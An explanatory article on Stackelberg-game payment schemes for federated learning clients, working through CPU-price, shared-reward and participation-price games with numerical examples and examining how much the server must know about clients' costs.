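# Stackelberg games for paying federated learning clients, and the problem of what the server must know

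## Why would a federated learning server need to pay its clients?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many owners hold, without gathering the data in one place. Each owner, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a server. The server coordinates the work and merges the changes into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phone keyboards and photo apps in mind. Hospitals and banks have since adopted it.

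Taking part uses a client's resources, and the client may get little in return. Researchers have therefore proposed paying clients, often through a Stackelberg game in which the server announces a payment and each client then decides how much to contribute. To choose the best payment, the server has to predict every client's response. The standard models make this possible by assuming that the server already knows the clients' costs and preferences. That assumption fits poorly with federated learning, which is meant to leave private information with the clients.

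### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical one. The server picks some of the currently eligible clients and sends them the latest model and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data, which slightly changes the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and sends the change back as an update. The server combines the updates, ignoring stragglers once enough clients have reported, and adjusts the shared model. Training a model for phones typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each.

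In the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, combining means taking a weighted average:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

Here $w^k_{t+1}$ is client $k$'s version of the model after local training, $n_k$ is the number of training examples that client holds, and $n$ is the total across clients. If there are two phones, one with 300 examples and the other with 100, the first phone's version gets three quarters of the weight. The first phone also does three times as much work, because a client that goes through its data $E$ times in batches of $B$ examples makes $E n_k / B$ small adjustments to the model per round. Clients with more data therefore have more influence and do more work, and many payment schemes simply pay for the amount of data.

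Federated learning differs from ordinary training in its rule of data locality, under which a client's raw training data stays with the client. Whether the rule should also protect other facts about a client, such as its costs, is a separate question.

### What taking part costs, and what it brings

A client uses processor time and electricity to train the model locally, and bandwidth to download the model and upload its update. McMahan and colleagues expected bandwidth to be the tighter limit on phones, with uploads at 1 megabyte per second or less.

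Sending updates also puts clients' privacy at risk, because an update contains information about the data used to compute it. The same paper points out that for a very simple language model that only registers which words occur, the non-zero entries of an update can reveal exactly which words the user typed. Data is harder to recover this way from the updates of larger models, but *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) still warns that a dishonest server could infer private details from individual updates. Two techniques reduce this risk. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of the clients' updates, and differential privacy adds noise so that a published result reveals very little about any one record or person.

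In return, clients get a benefit that *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025) describes as delayed, uncertain and shared among everyone who takes part. The paper calls the resulting reluctance the participation dilemma. A phone owner has especially little reason to take part, because the finished keyboard model goes out to users generally and one phone contributes only a tiny part of the training. If differential privacy works, the model comes out nearly the same whether or not a given person's data went in, so an owner who opts out gets nearly the same keyboard.

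A hospital with excellent records may already have a good model of its own, so joining would mostly improve the models of hospitals with worse data. Companies that train a model together may be competitors, and Avent and colleagues note the worry that a rival will contribute less and receive the same model. Some clients may contribute nothing. Such a free-rider can return the model it has just received, perhaps with a little noise added as a disguise, and still get the final version. Training usually still converges, according to Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, but the shared model is worse.

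The server also needs the right clients to take part. Zeng, Zeng and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* that a few clients with good data and fast machines improve a model more than many weak clients, who may even make it worse. The payment therefore has to attract the strong clients, who may have the least to gain from the model.

How a server could pay depends heavily on whether the clients are devices or organisations. The literature calls training across many phones or sensors "cross-device" and training among a few organisations "cross-silo". Avent and colleagues describe cross-silo training as having 2 to 100 clients, which are almost always reachable, have names and can take part in every round. Cross-device training can involve up to ten billion devices. Only a fraction are available at any moment, the server has no identifiers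 for them, and each will probably take part only once in a given task. A server could negotiate with forty hospitals and keep a record of how each one behaved, but it would have no such record for an anonymous phone that appears once.

### Do working systems pay?

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android, is the best documented case, and its engineers reduced the burden on clients. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) describes software that trains only while a phone is idle, charging and on an unmetered network, and stops if any of those conditions changes, to avoid affecting the owner's experience or mobile data use. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) explains that owners can switch training off in the settings, and mentions no payment for leaving it on.

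Nor does willingness look like the bottleneck. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report that 35.5 million phones were available at some point during 38 days of training a Japanese language model, and that only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work from the server. The remaining 6.5 million received some but could not finish it, for instance because the owner unplugged the phone. Money would have done nothing for the 20.5 million. (The figures cover only phones that the server saw as available, so they cannot show how many owners had opted out.)

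Google's newest system further reduces the phone's work. Phones now encrypt their training data and upload it once. Training happens in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of server hardware whose contents the operator is not supposed to be able to read, and which run only programs that Google has disclosed in advance. For the Japanese model, phones sent 17.8 million uploads in about six days, and training used all of them. The system does not meet the older definition of federated learning, because raw data leaves the phone, although in encrypted form. Daly and colleagues had already proposed a new definition in 2024, based on the client's control over its data, that does not require the data to stay on the device. Owners can still opt out, and the 2026 account again mentions no payment.

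Banks can have a better reason to join. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026) reports that, in an experiment, the shared model beat every bank's own model and came close to one trained on pooled data. Banks whose records held mostly one type of fraud learned to recognise another, with F1 scores above 0.94. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of frauds caught, and 1 is perfect.) *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026) mentions a similar joint project on cross-border payments by Google Cloud and SWIFT, the interbank messaging network. A bank might well join without payment for gains like these, though one that has already seen every kind of fraud would presumably gain less. As one alternative to money, Avent and colleagues discuss giving each partner a model whose quality matches its contribution.

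Some projects that train language models over the internet on other people's hardware do pay contributors. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model with open participation, in which contributors of computing power were rewarded through the Bittensor blockchain. A validator scores each update by how much it reduces the model's error on small batches of text. It also compares the reduction on text assigned to the contributor with the reduction on other text. If the update helps more on the other text, the score is negative, because the contributor has probably copied someone else's work.

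Contributors here are selling computing, whereas a hospital would be paid for the use of its private records, because the training text is mostly public web text that the project hands out. The validator can check for copying only because it also has the assigned text. It doesn't need to know what a contributor's electricity costs, because it scores what the contributor submits.

Reward rules of this sort can have unwanted effects. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) reports that an earlier Bittensor project encouraged participants to hoard their models by rewarding only the winner. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) aims for shared ownership. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on public text. No participant ever holds the whole model, and its value is meant to stay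 with the people who trained it.

None of these accounts describes a deployment that sets payments by solving a Stackelberg game. A private consortium could be using one without publishing the formula, but for now it seems safest to treat the academic schemes as proposals. The schemes also fit practice poorly. Zeng and colleagues found in their survey that most research on incentives concerned the many-device setting, where Google appears to manage without paying anybody, and that it had largely neglected federated learning among organisations, where Avent and colleagues thought incentives mattered most.

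### The vocabulary, from one small purchase

Economists treat a payment problem of this kind as a game, meaning any situation in which each player's result depends on what the others do. Suppose a grocer buys honey from a beekeeper and resells it at €10 a jar. The beekeeper's costs climb as she collects from hives further away, so that $q$ jars cost her $0.05q^2$ euros. If the grocer offers $p$ euros a jar, she earns

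$$pq - 0.05q^2.$$

This is her payoff function, the formula giving what a player gains or loses from every combination of actions. The grocer's is $(10-p)q$.

At €4 a jar, she makes the most profit by supplying 40 jars. The fortieth costs her €3.95 to produce, and the forty-first would cost €4.05, which is more than she would be paid for it. The same calculation at other prices gives $q = 10p$. This is her response function, which gives the contribution she would choose for each payment the grocer might offer.

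The figure 0.05 is the beekeeper's type, the private fact that fixes her payoff function. Under complete information, the grocer knows this figure and can work out before making any offer that €4 will bring 40 jars. Under incomplete information, he may know only that the figure is either 0.05 or 0.10, with even odds. If it is 0.10, €4 brings 20 jars, so he expects 30 on average but will get either 40 or 20.

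With a second beekeeper, each seller also has to consider what the other will do. If the two have identical costs, the grocer could offer €160 for them to split in proportion to the jars each brings, instead of naming a price per jar. If both bring 20, each receives €80, spends €20 and keeps €60. If one brought 30 while the other stayed at 20, she would keep €51, and if she brought only 10, she would keep about €48. Bringing 20 jars each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing her own choice alone.

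The same pieces reappear in federated learning with data or computing power in place of honey. Zeng and colleagues write client $i$'s profit as

$$\pi_i = p_i - c_i(q_i, \theta_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the payment, $q_i$ the contribution, $\theta_i$ the type and $c_i$ the cost that follows from the last two. The server's profit is the value it gets from all the contributions minus the sum of the payments. A payment need not be cash in their account: it can also be reputation or a share in the trained model.

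A grocer who names his price first is the leader in a game that the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described in his 1934 book *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* ("Market Structure and Equilibrium"). The players in his game were competing firms, one of which fixed its output before the others chose theirs. Moving first can help because the leader cannot reverse its choice. A rival that sees the leader committed to a large output does best to produce less, so the leader earns more than it would if both had chosen at the same time.

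## How does a leader-follower game set the payments?

The grocer has to name a price before he sees how much honey arrives, so he works from the end of the game back to the start. At $p$ euros a jar the beekeeper will bring $10p$ jars. He makes $10-p$ on each, for a profit of

$$10p\,(10-p),$$

which is largest at $p = 5$. She brings 50 jars, he earns €250 (at €4 he would have made €240), and she keeps €125 after costs. Economists call this method backward induction: solve the followers' choice first, then choose the leader's action in the light of it. The price of €5 together with her response of 50 jars is the Stackelberg equilibrium.

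Zeng and colleagues give the same recipe in general form for federated learning. The server differentiates each client's profit with respect to that client's contribution $q_i$ and sets the result to zero, which finds the point where a little more work would earn exactly what it costs. This gives a response function $q_i = g_i(\Phi)$, where $\Phi$ is whatever the server announces. The server then substitutes all the response functions into its own profit, which now depends on $\Phi$ alone, and maximises it. If the clients affect one another's earnings, their responses are harder to compute, because the server has to find the Nash equilibrium among them for every $\Phi$ it might announce.

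All this works only if the leader can write down the response functions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of models whose predictions change what they predict, states this assumption explicitly for Stackelberg games in general.

This matters more than the honey example suggests. If the beekeeper's costs were twice as high, the grocer's best price would still be €5, although he would get only 25 jars. The price stays the same because he can resell any number of jars at €10 each. A server gains less and less from each extra unit of data or computing power, so its best payment does depend on the clients' costs.

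### Paying for computing power

In the simplest of the well-known games, the server pays clients for processor speed. Sarikaya and Ercetin (2019), in *Motivating Workers in Federated Learning*, considered a server that waits for every client to report before it updates the model, so the slowest client determines how long each update takes. They cite experiments on Amazon's cloud in which some machines ran five times slower than typical.

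In this CPU-price game, client $i$ runs its processor at speed $f_i$, in cycles per second, and the server pays it $p_i$ per unit of speed. The client's profit is

$$p_i f_i - \kappa c_i f_i^2,$$

where $c_i$ is the number of cycles that its task takes and $\kappa$ depends on the design of the chip. The energy cost grows with the square of the speed, just as the beekeeper's costs grew with the square of her output. Setting the derivative $p_i - 2\kappa c_i f_i$ to zero gives the response function

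$$f_i = \frac{p_i}{2\kappa c_i}.$$

A client whose processor cannot go that fast runs at its maximum speed instead.

The server wants short rounds and low payments. It chooses prices to minimise

$$V\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i T_i\big] + \sum_i p_i f_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i f_i \le B.$$

Here $T_i$ is the time client $i$ takes, $V$ is the weight the server puts on speed, and $B$ is the server's budget. The times are random and exponentially distributed. The mean time should be $c_i/f_i$, so that a task of 1,000 cycles at 500 cycles per second takes two seconds on average. The paper's text mistakenly gives the mean as $f_i/c_i$, which would make a faster processor take longer, but the lemma that follows correctly treats $f_i/c_i$ as the rate.

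With two clients whose rates are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the expected wait for the slower one is

$$\frac{1}{r_1} + \frac{1}{r_2} - \frac{1}{r_1 + r_2}.$$

If two clients each take one second on average, the server waits 1.5 seconds on average, because it has to wait for the slower one. With more clients, the expression for the average wait has a term for every possible group of them, and Sarikaya and Ercetin found no simple formula for the best prices. They did show that a server spends its whole budget if it gives enough weight to speed.

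A formula does exist for $K$ identical clients. Favouring one of them would be pointless, since the server would end up waiting for the others, so each receives an equal share $B/K$. Its payment is also $p f = p^2/(2\kappa c)$. Equating the two gives

$$p = \sqrt{\frac{2B\kappa c}{K}}.$$

Suppose the budget is 100 and $\kappa c = 0.5$. With four clients, the price is 5 and each client runs at speed 5. With sixteen, the price and each client's speed both drop to 2.5. The server then buys 40 units of speed in total instead of 20, but it waits more than three times as long per round, because each client runs at half the speed and the server has to wait for more of them.

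Hiring more clients can still shorten training, because their data is more varied, so the model needs fewer rounds. Sarikaya and Ercetin simulated this by training a very small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with clients whose tasks took from 500 to 1,500 cycles. Total training time fell as they added clients, then rose once the waiting outweighed the benefit. The best number of clients was higher when the budget was larger or the accuracy target stricter.

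That trade-off is probably the paper's most useful result. The pricing formula applies only when all clients are alike. With real phones, the server would have to find out every $c_i$ and then compute a separate price for each phone numerically.

### Splitting one reward

A server can avoid setting individual prices by announcing a single sum for all the clients to share. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning-based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*, analysed this shared-reward game. The server offers a total reward $\tau$, and clients split it in proportion to the data they use for training, much as the two beekeepers split €160 in proportion to their jars. If client $n$ uses $x_n$ units of data, at a cost of $c_n$ per unit for computing and communication, and all clients together use $X$, its profit is

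$$\frac{x_n}{X}\,\tau - c_n x_n.$$

Using more data raises a client's share of the reward, but it also lowers what each unit of data earns. Setting the derivative to zero balances these effects against the cost:

$$\frac{\tau}{X} - \frac{\tau x_n}{X^2} = c_n.$$

One such equation holds for each of the $M$ clients that contribute anything. Adding them up removes the individual amounts, because the $x_n$ sum to $X$. With $S$ for the sum of the active clients' unit costs, the total is

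$$\frac{M\tau}{X} - \frac{\tau}{X} = S, \qquad\text{so}\qquad X = \frac{(M-1)\,\tau}{S}.$$

Putting this back into the equation for a single client gives

$$x_n = X\left(1 - \frac{(M-1)\,c_n}{S}\right).$$

The bracketed term is the client's share of the reward. If it is negative, the client's costs are too high and it does not take part. The scheme works only if clients compete, because a lone client collects the entire reward however little data it uses. It therefore uses as little as it can, and the total is zero.

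The server's side needs a value for data. Zhan and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of MNIST and found that accuracy rose quickly at first and then more and more slowly, roughly along a logarithmic curve. In their experiments the server's payoff is accordingly

$$10\ln(1+X) - \tau.$$

Take their example with two clients, whose unit costs are 1.5 and 4. Then $S = 5.5$ and $X = \tau/5.5$, so the server has to maximise $10\ln(1+\tau/5.5) - \tau$. The derivative is $10/(5.5+\tau) - 1$, which is zero at

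$$\tau = 10 - S = 4.5.$$

The clients contribute about 0.82 units in total, 0.60 from the cheaper one and 0.22 from the other. The server's payoff is $10\ln(1.818) - 4.5$, or about 1.48.

(Anyone checking this against the paper will find two factors of ten, one in front of the benefit function and one inside it. Using both would put the best reward at 94.5. The reported results fit only one.)

Raising the cheaper client's cost from 1.5 to 3.5 lowers the server's best reward to 2.5 and that client's contribution to 0.18. The server offers less because each euro of reward now brings in less data, and at these prices it prefers to buy less. The other client's profit rises from 0.33 to 0.54, even though the reward has shrunk by almost half, because its rival is now weaker.

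A leader can count on doing at least as well as it would if everyone chose at the same time, but not on ending up with more than the follower. In the original version of the example, the cheaper client makes a profit of 2.38 and the server makes only 1.48. *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning* (Tu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) mentions the weaker property, but it also explains the first-mover advantage partly by the common claim that the leader ends up with more than the follower.

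Competition among clients shifts the gains towards the server. When Zhan and colleagues increased the number of clients from two to ten, with costs drawn at random, the server's payoff rose from about 3.2 to 7.2. The average client's profit fell by 94.8%, even though the total reward rose. Clients with a choice of projects might well avoid a crowded one, but the model can't represent this because it fixes the set of clients for each training period.

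A more basic limitation is that Zhan and colleagues assume every client's data has equal quality and comes from the same distribution, so a clinic with a thousand scans of a rare disease earns as much as one with a thousand routine scans. They also built a version in which software learns the reward from experience, but it divides the money by the same rule.

### Paying clients to join more often

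Luo, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive Mechanism Design for Unbiased Federated Learning with Randomized Client Participation*, designed payments for clients whose data differ. A server that pays only the clients with the most data or the fastest machines will train on those clients alone, and the model may then do badly on everyone else's data. Paying all clients to join every round would be too expensive. Their solution, the participation-price game, has every client join some of the time.

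Client $n$ chooses the probability $q_n$ with which it joins a round, and the server pays it $p_n q_n$. The server divides each update by the client's probability so that frequent participants don't dominate the model. An update from a client that joins one round in ten is multiplied by ten, for example. On average, the combined update equals the one full participation would give.

Joining costs the client $c_n q_n^2$. Unlike in the other two games, the client may also want the finished model. Luo and colleagues assign the client a value $v_n$ for each unit by which the shared model's loss, a measure of its error, is lower than that of the model the client could train alone.

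The server's aim is the lowest possible loss after $R$ rounds within its budget. Backward induction needs a formula that links the loss to the clients' probabilities, and no exact one exists, because the only way to find out how a given set of probabilities affects the model is to train it. Luo and colleagues therefore proved an upper limit on the loss and used that in its place:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(w^R)\big] - F^* \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{R} + \frac{\alpha}{R}\sum_n h_n\left(\frac{1}{q_n} - 1\right).$$

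The left side is the gap between the expected loss and the lowest achievable loss. On the right, $h_n$ is $(a_n G_n)^2$, where $a_n$ is the client's share of all the data and $G_n$ is an upper limit on how strongly that data can pull the model in one step. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ do not depend on the participation probabilities $q_n$. If every client always joins, the sum is zero. If a client joins half the time, the factor $1/q_n - 1$ is 1, at one round in ten it is 9, and at one in a hundred it is 99. The bound therefore rises most when a client with a lot of unusual data rarely joins.

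The server minimises an upper limit on the loss, which may be well above the loss it actually gets. The proof also requires a loss function with a single lowest point and no flat stretches, and neural networks generally do not have one. Luo and colleagues answer that some stand-in for the real loss is unavoidable before training and that their field commonly uses limits of this sort. This is fair, but the limit's accuracy still has to be tested by experiment.

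With the limit in place, the client's problem becomes solvable. Setting the derivative of its payoff to zero and rearranging gives the price that will make it choose $q_n$:

$$p_n = 2c_n q_n - \frac{\alpha\, h_n v_n}{R\, q_n^2}.$$

The first term is the client's cost of joining slightly more often. The second is what the client gains from the resulting improvement in the model, so the server only has to pay the difference. The server then finds the probabilities that minimise the limit within its budget and uses this formula to calculate the prices. Because the budget condition is not convex, a standard solver could miss the best solution. Luo and colleagues instead fix the clients' total cost at a trial value, solve the easier problem that remains, and repeat for other values.

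Suppose two clients have the same data and place the same low value on the model, but one has eight times the cost of the other. In the solution, the higher-cost client joins half as often and gets four times the price. The server pays this client more because the client's data would otherwise almost vanish from the training. Clients that value the model more get lower prices because they already have a reason to take part, and they join less often than otherwise similar clients.

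If $v_n$ is above $1/(3\lambda)$, the second term outweighs the first and the price is negative, which means that the client pays the server. Here $\lambda$ is the amount by which one more unit of budget would lower the limit on the loss, so a client pays once an improvement is worth more to it than a third of what the server would have to spend to achieve it. The threshold is the same for all clients that join some but not all of the time, whatever their costs or data. In a test with artificial data, none of the 40 clients paid when the average $v_n$ was zero, three paid when it was 4,000, and five paid when it was 80,000.

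The formula probably overstates what real clients would pay the server, especially when there are thousands of them. A client receives the shared model whether it joins or not, so the free-riding problem ought to apply. It pays in this game because the upper bound on the loss goes to infinity as its probability of participating approaches zero, so it expects to ruin the model by leaving. In reality, the other clients would still train a usable model on their own data, though it would suit the absent client less well. Payments to the server seem more plausible in a consortium of a dozen hospitals, where each one's records make a visible difference.

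To test the prices, Luo and colleagues connected 40 Raspberry Pis (cheap computers on a single circuit board) over Wi-Fi to a laptop that acted as the server. They spread three datasets unevenly over the devices. For MNIST, each device had between one and six of the ten digits. The model was logistic regression, a simple classifier that meets the conditions of the proof. They compared the game's prices with a uniform price and with prices proportional to the amount of data, using the same budget for each and averaging over 20 runs. The table shows how many seconds training took to reach a target accuracy.

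| Dataset | Prices from the game | Prices by amount of data | Uniform price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 668 | 759 | 871 |
| MNIST (digits) | 411 | 1,096 | 1,767 |
| EMNIST (lower-case letters) | 1,412 | 1,766 | 2,645 |

The paper's introduction says the game's prices took 69% less time than uniform pricing on MNIST, but the times in the table give a figure of 77%. The paper does not explain the difference. The saving was 23% on the artificial data and 47% on EMNIST.

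These large savings suggest that the limit on the loss is a good enough guide for a simple model. The experiment used real devices, but Luo and colleagues drew the clients' costs and values at random, and the devices joined with the probabilities that the equations gave them. The experiment therefore shows that training speeds up if clients respond as the equations predict, but it could not test whether the owners of such devices would respond that way.

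### What has become of the form

All three games are now of historical interest. Their experiments used digits, letters and artificial data, with models that were very small even for the time. The two-stage form has lasted much better than the specific formulas, and researchers have since used it for purposes other than setting a price.

FLamma is an example without any money. Javaherian, Turney and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive-Compatible Federated Learning with Stackelberg Game Modeling*, have the server announce a decay factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which scales the influence that clients have on the shared model. Each client then decides how many times to go through its data before sending an update. If it makes $e_i$ passes, its payoff is

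$$\gamma\,\omega_i e_i - c_i e_i^2, \qquad\text{which is largest at}\qquad e_i = \frac{\gamma\,\omega_i}{2c_i}.$$

The response has the same form as in the CPU-price game, with influence in place of money. The factor $\omega_i$ measures how close the client's version of the model is to the shared one. The server's payoff includes a penalty $t\gamma^2$ that grows with the number of rounds $t$, so the server lowers $\gamma$ as training goes on. Clients whose models agree with the majority have more influence early on and gradually lose this advantage.

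The published solution for $\gamma$ has a gap. The server's payoff adds up terms for all the clients, but the formula for the best $\gamma$ contains the figures of only one. With the sums restored it would be

$$\gamma = \frac{\sum_i \omega_i}{2t - \sum_i \omega_i/c_i},$$

or simply 1 in early rounds, when this expression is above 1 or its denominator is not positive.

In the reported results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, FLamma reached 56.5% accuracy when each client held only a few categories. Plain averaging, the method of McMahan and colleagues, reached 22.5%, and the best of the other methods reached 40.4%. Accuracy also differed much less from client to client, with a variance of 242 against 1,615 for plain averaging. But the experiments, as Javaherian and colleagues describe them, had every client train for ten local iterations. If so, the clients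 made no choice, and the improvement presumably came from how the server selected and weighted them. Javaherian and colleagues also say that the decay factor needs tuning for each task, although the game is supposed to determine it.

It is also unclear why a phone owner would spend battery power to gain influence over a keyboard model, though a hospital might contribute resources for such influence if it wants the shared model to suit its own patients.

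Other recent games still use payments but give the players more to decide. In *Degree of Staleness-Aware Data Updating in Federated Learning* (2025), the server announces a payment and a conservation rate, the fraction of old data that clients carry over to the next round. At a rate of 0.8, a client with 1,000 records keeps 800 and then chooses how many new ones to add. In *FEDBUD* (2026), each client makes two choices in every round, including a privacy budget that sets how much its updates may reveal. Both papers solve the clients' problem first and then the server's. The calculation is harder than in older games because choices in one round affect later rounds.

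### Who leads, and what changes hands

A server might buy things other than data, processor speed and participation. Zeng and colleagues also list the client's privacy and the accuracy of the client's own model, for which the server can offer a rate per level of accuracy. In one game that Tu and colleagues review, the server buys electricity from the owners of wireless chargers to power the small devices that do the training.

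The server is not always the leader. In *Fair Allocation of Bandwidth At Edge Servers For Concurrent Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2024), the owners of local network equipment lead by setting bandwidth prices, and several federated learning servers follow by deciding how much to buy for their clients. In Wu, Fang and Wang's *Stackelberg Game Based Performance Optimization in Digital Twin Assisted Federated Learning* (2025), the clients lead as a group, choosing their settings to save energy, and the server then divides up its own computing capacity to reduce delay. This game involves no payments. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Incentive-Compatible AI training Under Renewable-Energy Constraints* (2026) describes leader-follower models as widely used for this kind of problem, but its own game has no leader because the players choose simultaneously.

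The idea of clients as leaders predates all three main games. In *Joint Service Pricing and Cooperative Relay Communication for Federated Learning*, Feng, Niyato and colleagues (2018) made the clients leaders because sellers usually name their prices before buyers decide. Each phone sets a price per unit of training data, and the model owner then chooses how much to buy from each. The phones can also forward one another's updates for a fee, which saves energy when the owner's access point is far away. This complicates pricing, because a phone that sells more data takes longer to train and may finish too late to use another phone as a relay.

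Zeng and colleagues note that most studies make the server the leader, and that the two arrangements rest on different assumptions about the market which nobody had properly justified. The choice of leader also affects what each side must know. In the game of Feng and colleagues, backward induction starts with the buyer, who keeps buying from a phone until another unit of its data would be worth less than the price. The buyer can do this without knowing the phones' costs, because the phones have already set their prices. The phones have to predict instead, so they need to know what the data is worth to the buyer and, because they compete, what their rivals' costs are.

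## What must the server know about each client?

To predict how clients will respond, the server needs different facts about them in each of the three main games.

| Game | What the server pays for | Facts about clients that the server needs |
|---|---|---|
| CPU-price game | Processor speed | Every client's computing cost: the cycles its task takes, the energy coefficient of its chip and its maximum speed |
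| Shared-reward game | Data | The sum of the clients' unit costs, and the set of active clients |
| Participation-price game | Probability of joining a round | Every client's cost of joining, valuation of the model, share of all the data, and gradient-size bound |

The gradient-size bound is $G_n$, the upper limit on how strongly a client's data can pull the model in one step.

Sarikaya and Ercetin do not explain how the server would find out clients' costs in the CPU-price game. Luo and colleagues acknowledge the gap in a footnote: "Our mechanism assumes complete information, focusing on evaluating clients' contribution". They call incomplete information more realistic and suggest handling it with Bayesian methods, in which the server would use the probability of each possible client type. They expect the calculation to be more complex but otherwise similar.

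### Predicting a response without knowing the whole payoff

To set a payment, the server only needs to know each client's response function. This is less than complete information, because many payoff functions share the same response function. For example, adding a constant to a client's payoff, or doubling the whole payoff, doesn't change the client's best contribution.

A game by Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *How Can Incentives and Cut Layer Selection Influence Data Contribution*, shows this well. It concerns split federated learning, in which clients train only the first layers of the model and the server trains the rest. Clients divide a reward $R$ in proportion to their data, as in the shared-reward game, and client $n$'s payoff is

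$$\psi_n R\,\frac{d_n}{D} - H_n d_n - I_n + S.$$

Here $d_n$ is the client's data, $D$ is the total, $\psi_n$ is the weight the client puts on money, and $H_n$ is the energy used per unit of data. $I_n$ is the fixed energy used for communication, and $S$ is the client's satisfaction from using the model. $I_n$ and $S$ are constants, so they drop out of the derivative. The client's response depends only on the ratio $H_n/\psi_n$, so the server doesn't have to find out whether a client has an efficient processor or cares a lot about money.

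The constants do matter when the client decides whether to join at all. In the shared-reward example, where the two clients have unit costs of 1.5 and 4 and the reward is 4.5, the higher-cost client makes a profit of 0.33. If setting up the software costs each client another 0.5, neither client's formula for the amount of data changes, but the higher-cost client now loses 0.17 by taking part. If it foresees this and stays away, the other client can collect the whole 4.5 for almost no data. A server that knew about the fixed cost would raise the reward to about 6.7, just enough to keep both clients, and its payoff would be 1.26 instead of 1.48.

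Fixed costs matter more as the number of clients grows, because each of $N$ identical clients keeps only $1/N^2$ of the reward. If ten such clients share a reward of 100, each receives 10, spends 9 on contributing data and keeps 1, so a fixed cost of 1 would reduce its profit to zero.

When Lee and colleagues plotted the clients' payoffs, they set $S$, a client's satisfaction with the finished model, to one million to keep the payoffs above zero. This assumes that clients will join. $S$ also probably doesn't belong in the decision, because satisfaction with the model is a reason to join only if clients that stay away don't get it.

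The participation-price game has a similar constant, the quality of the model a client could train alone. This constant does not affect the price. But if a consortium shares its model only with members, a hospital that already has a good model of its own will be among the first to leave, and the server cannot predict this from the response function.

The server also has to know how much it gains from a client's response. Two phones might run at the same speed for the same price, one because its chip is inefficient and the other because its task is long. The server would wait longer for the phone with the long task, so it needs to know the number of cycles in each phone's task separately from the phone's energy coefficient.

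### Formulas, parameters and totals

A server could be wrong about only the formula for a client's response, or only the numbers to put into it. Researchers mostly choose the formulas in these games for convenience. Luo and colleagues assume that a client's cost grows with the square of its probability of joining to keep the analysis tractable, though they say their theoretical results hold for any exponent above 1.

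The exponent still affects the actual prices. Suppose a client in the CPU-price game runs at speed 4 when the price is 4. If its energy cost grows with the square of its speed, doubling the price doubles the speed to 8. If the cost grows with the cube, the speed rises only to about 5.7. Both formulas fit the first observation, so the server needs to see the client's response to at least one more price to tell them apart.

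Luo and colleagues remark that a server can often obtain the parameters "through measurement in practice". This is plausible for some of them. A server that supplies the training program can estimate how many cycles it takes, and the energy coefficient probably follows from the phone's model. The gradient-size bound is harder to measure. Luo and colleagues propose that participating clients send back the sizes of their gradients during training, but the server must set prices before training starts, and clients that never join would send nothing.

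The costs and valuations in the participation-price game seem the hardest to measure. A client's cost of joining includes what it could have earned by using its time and equipment for something else, and its valuation of the model is a preference.

The shared-reward game needs much less. With the payoff that Zhan and colleagues used in their experiments, the best reward for $M$ active clients whose unit costs add up to $S$ (here a sum of costs again) is

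$$\tau = 10 - \frac{S}{M-1}.$$

The server therefore sets the same reward for two clients with costs of 1.5 and 4 as for two with costs of 2.5 and 3. It doesn't need to know the individual costs.

The server does need to know which clients are active, and it can't work this out from the total of their unit costs alone. Suppose a third client has a unit cost of 7. The first two use data up to the point where each unit earns 5.5, so the third would lose money and stays out. If the server included the third client's cost in the total, it would offer a reward of 3.75 instead of 4.5. If that client's cost were 5, it would join, and the best reward would rise to 4.75. The server therefore has to know at least whether each client's cost is above or below the threshold.

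The formula also assumes that every client has as much data as it wants to use. If the cheaper of the two original clients had only 0.3 units, a reward of 4.5 would bring in 0.58 units in total instead of 0.82. To allow for this, the server would have to know which clients will run out and how much data each of those has.

### What a mistake costs

If the server believes the two clients' costs add up to 7.5 when they actually add up to 5.5, it offers 2.5 instead of 4.5, and its payoff falls by 16%, from about 1.48 to 1.25. The table gives the results for other beliefs, assuming the clients know each other's costs and respond as the game predicts.

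| Sum of costs the server believes | Reward it offers | Data it receives | Its payoff | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 6.5 | 1.18 | 1.30 | 12% |
| 5.5 (correct) | 4.5 | 0.82 | 1.48 | none |
| 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.64 | 1.42 | 4% |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 16% |
| 10 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Small errors in estimating clients' costs barely reduce the server's payoff, because the payoff is nearly flat around the best reward. Halving such an error cuts the loss to about a quarter. But a server that greatly overestimates the costs abandons a project worth running.

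The clients lose more than the server does. Their profits are proportional to the reward, so an offer of 2.5 instead of 4.5 costs them 1.21 between them, about five times the server's loss of 0.23. The server might not even suspect a mistake. With costs of 7.5, it would have expected 0.33 units of data and a payoff of 0.38, so the actual result would look like good news. (A careful server would notice that it had received too much data for costs of 7.5, and could correct its estimate.)

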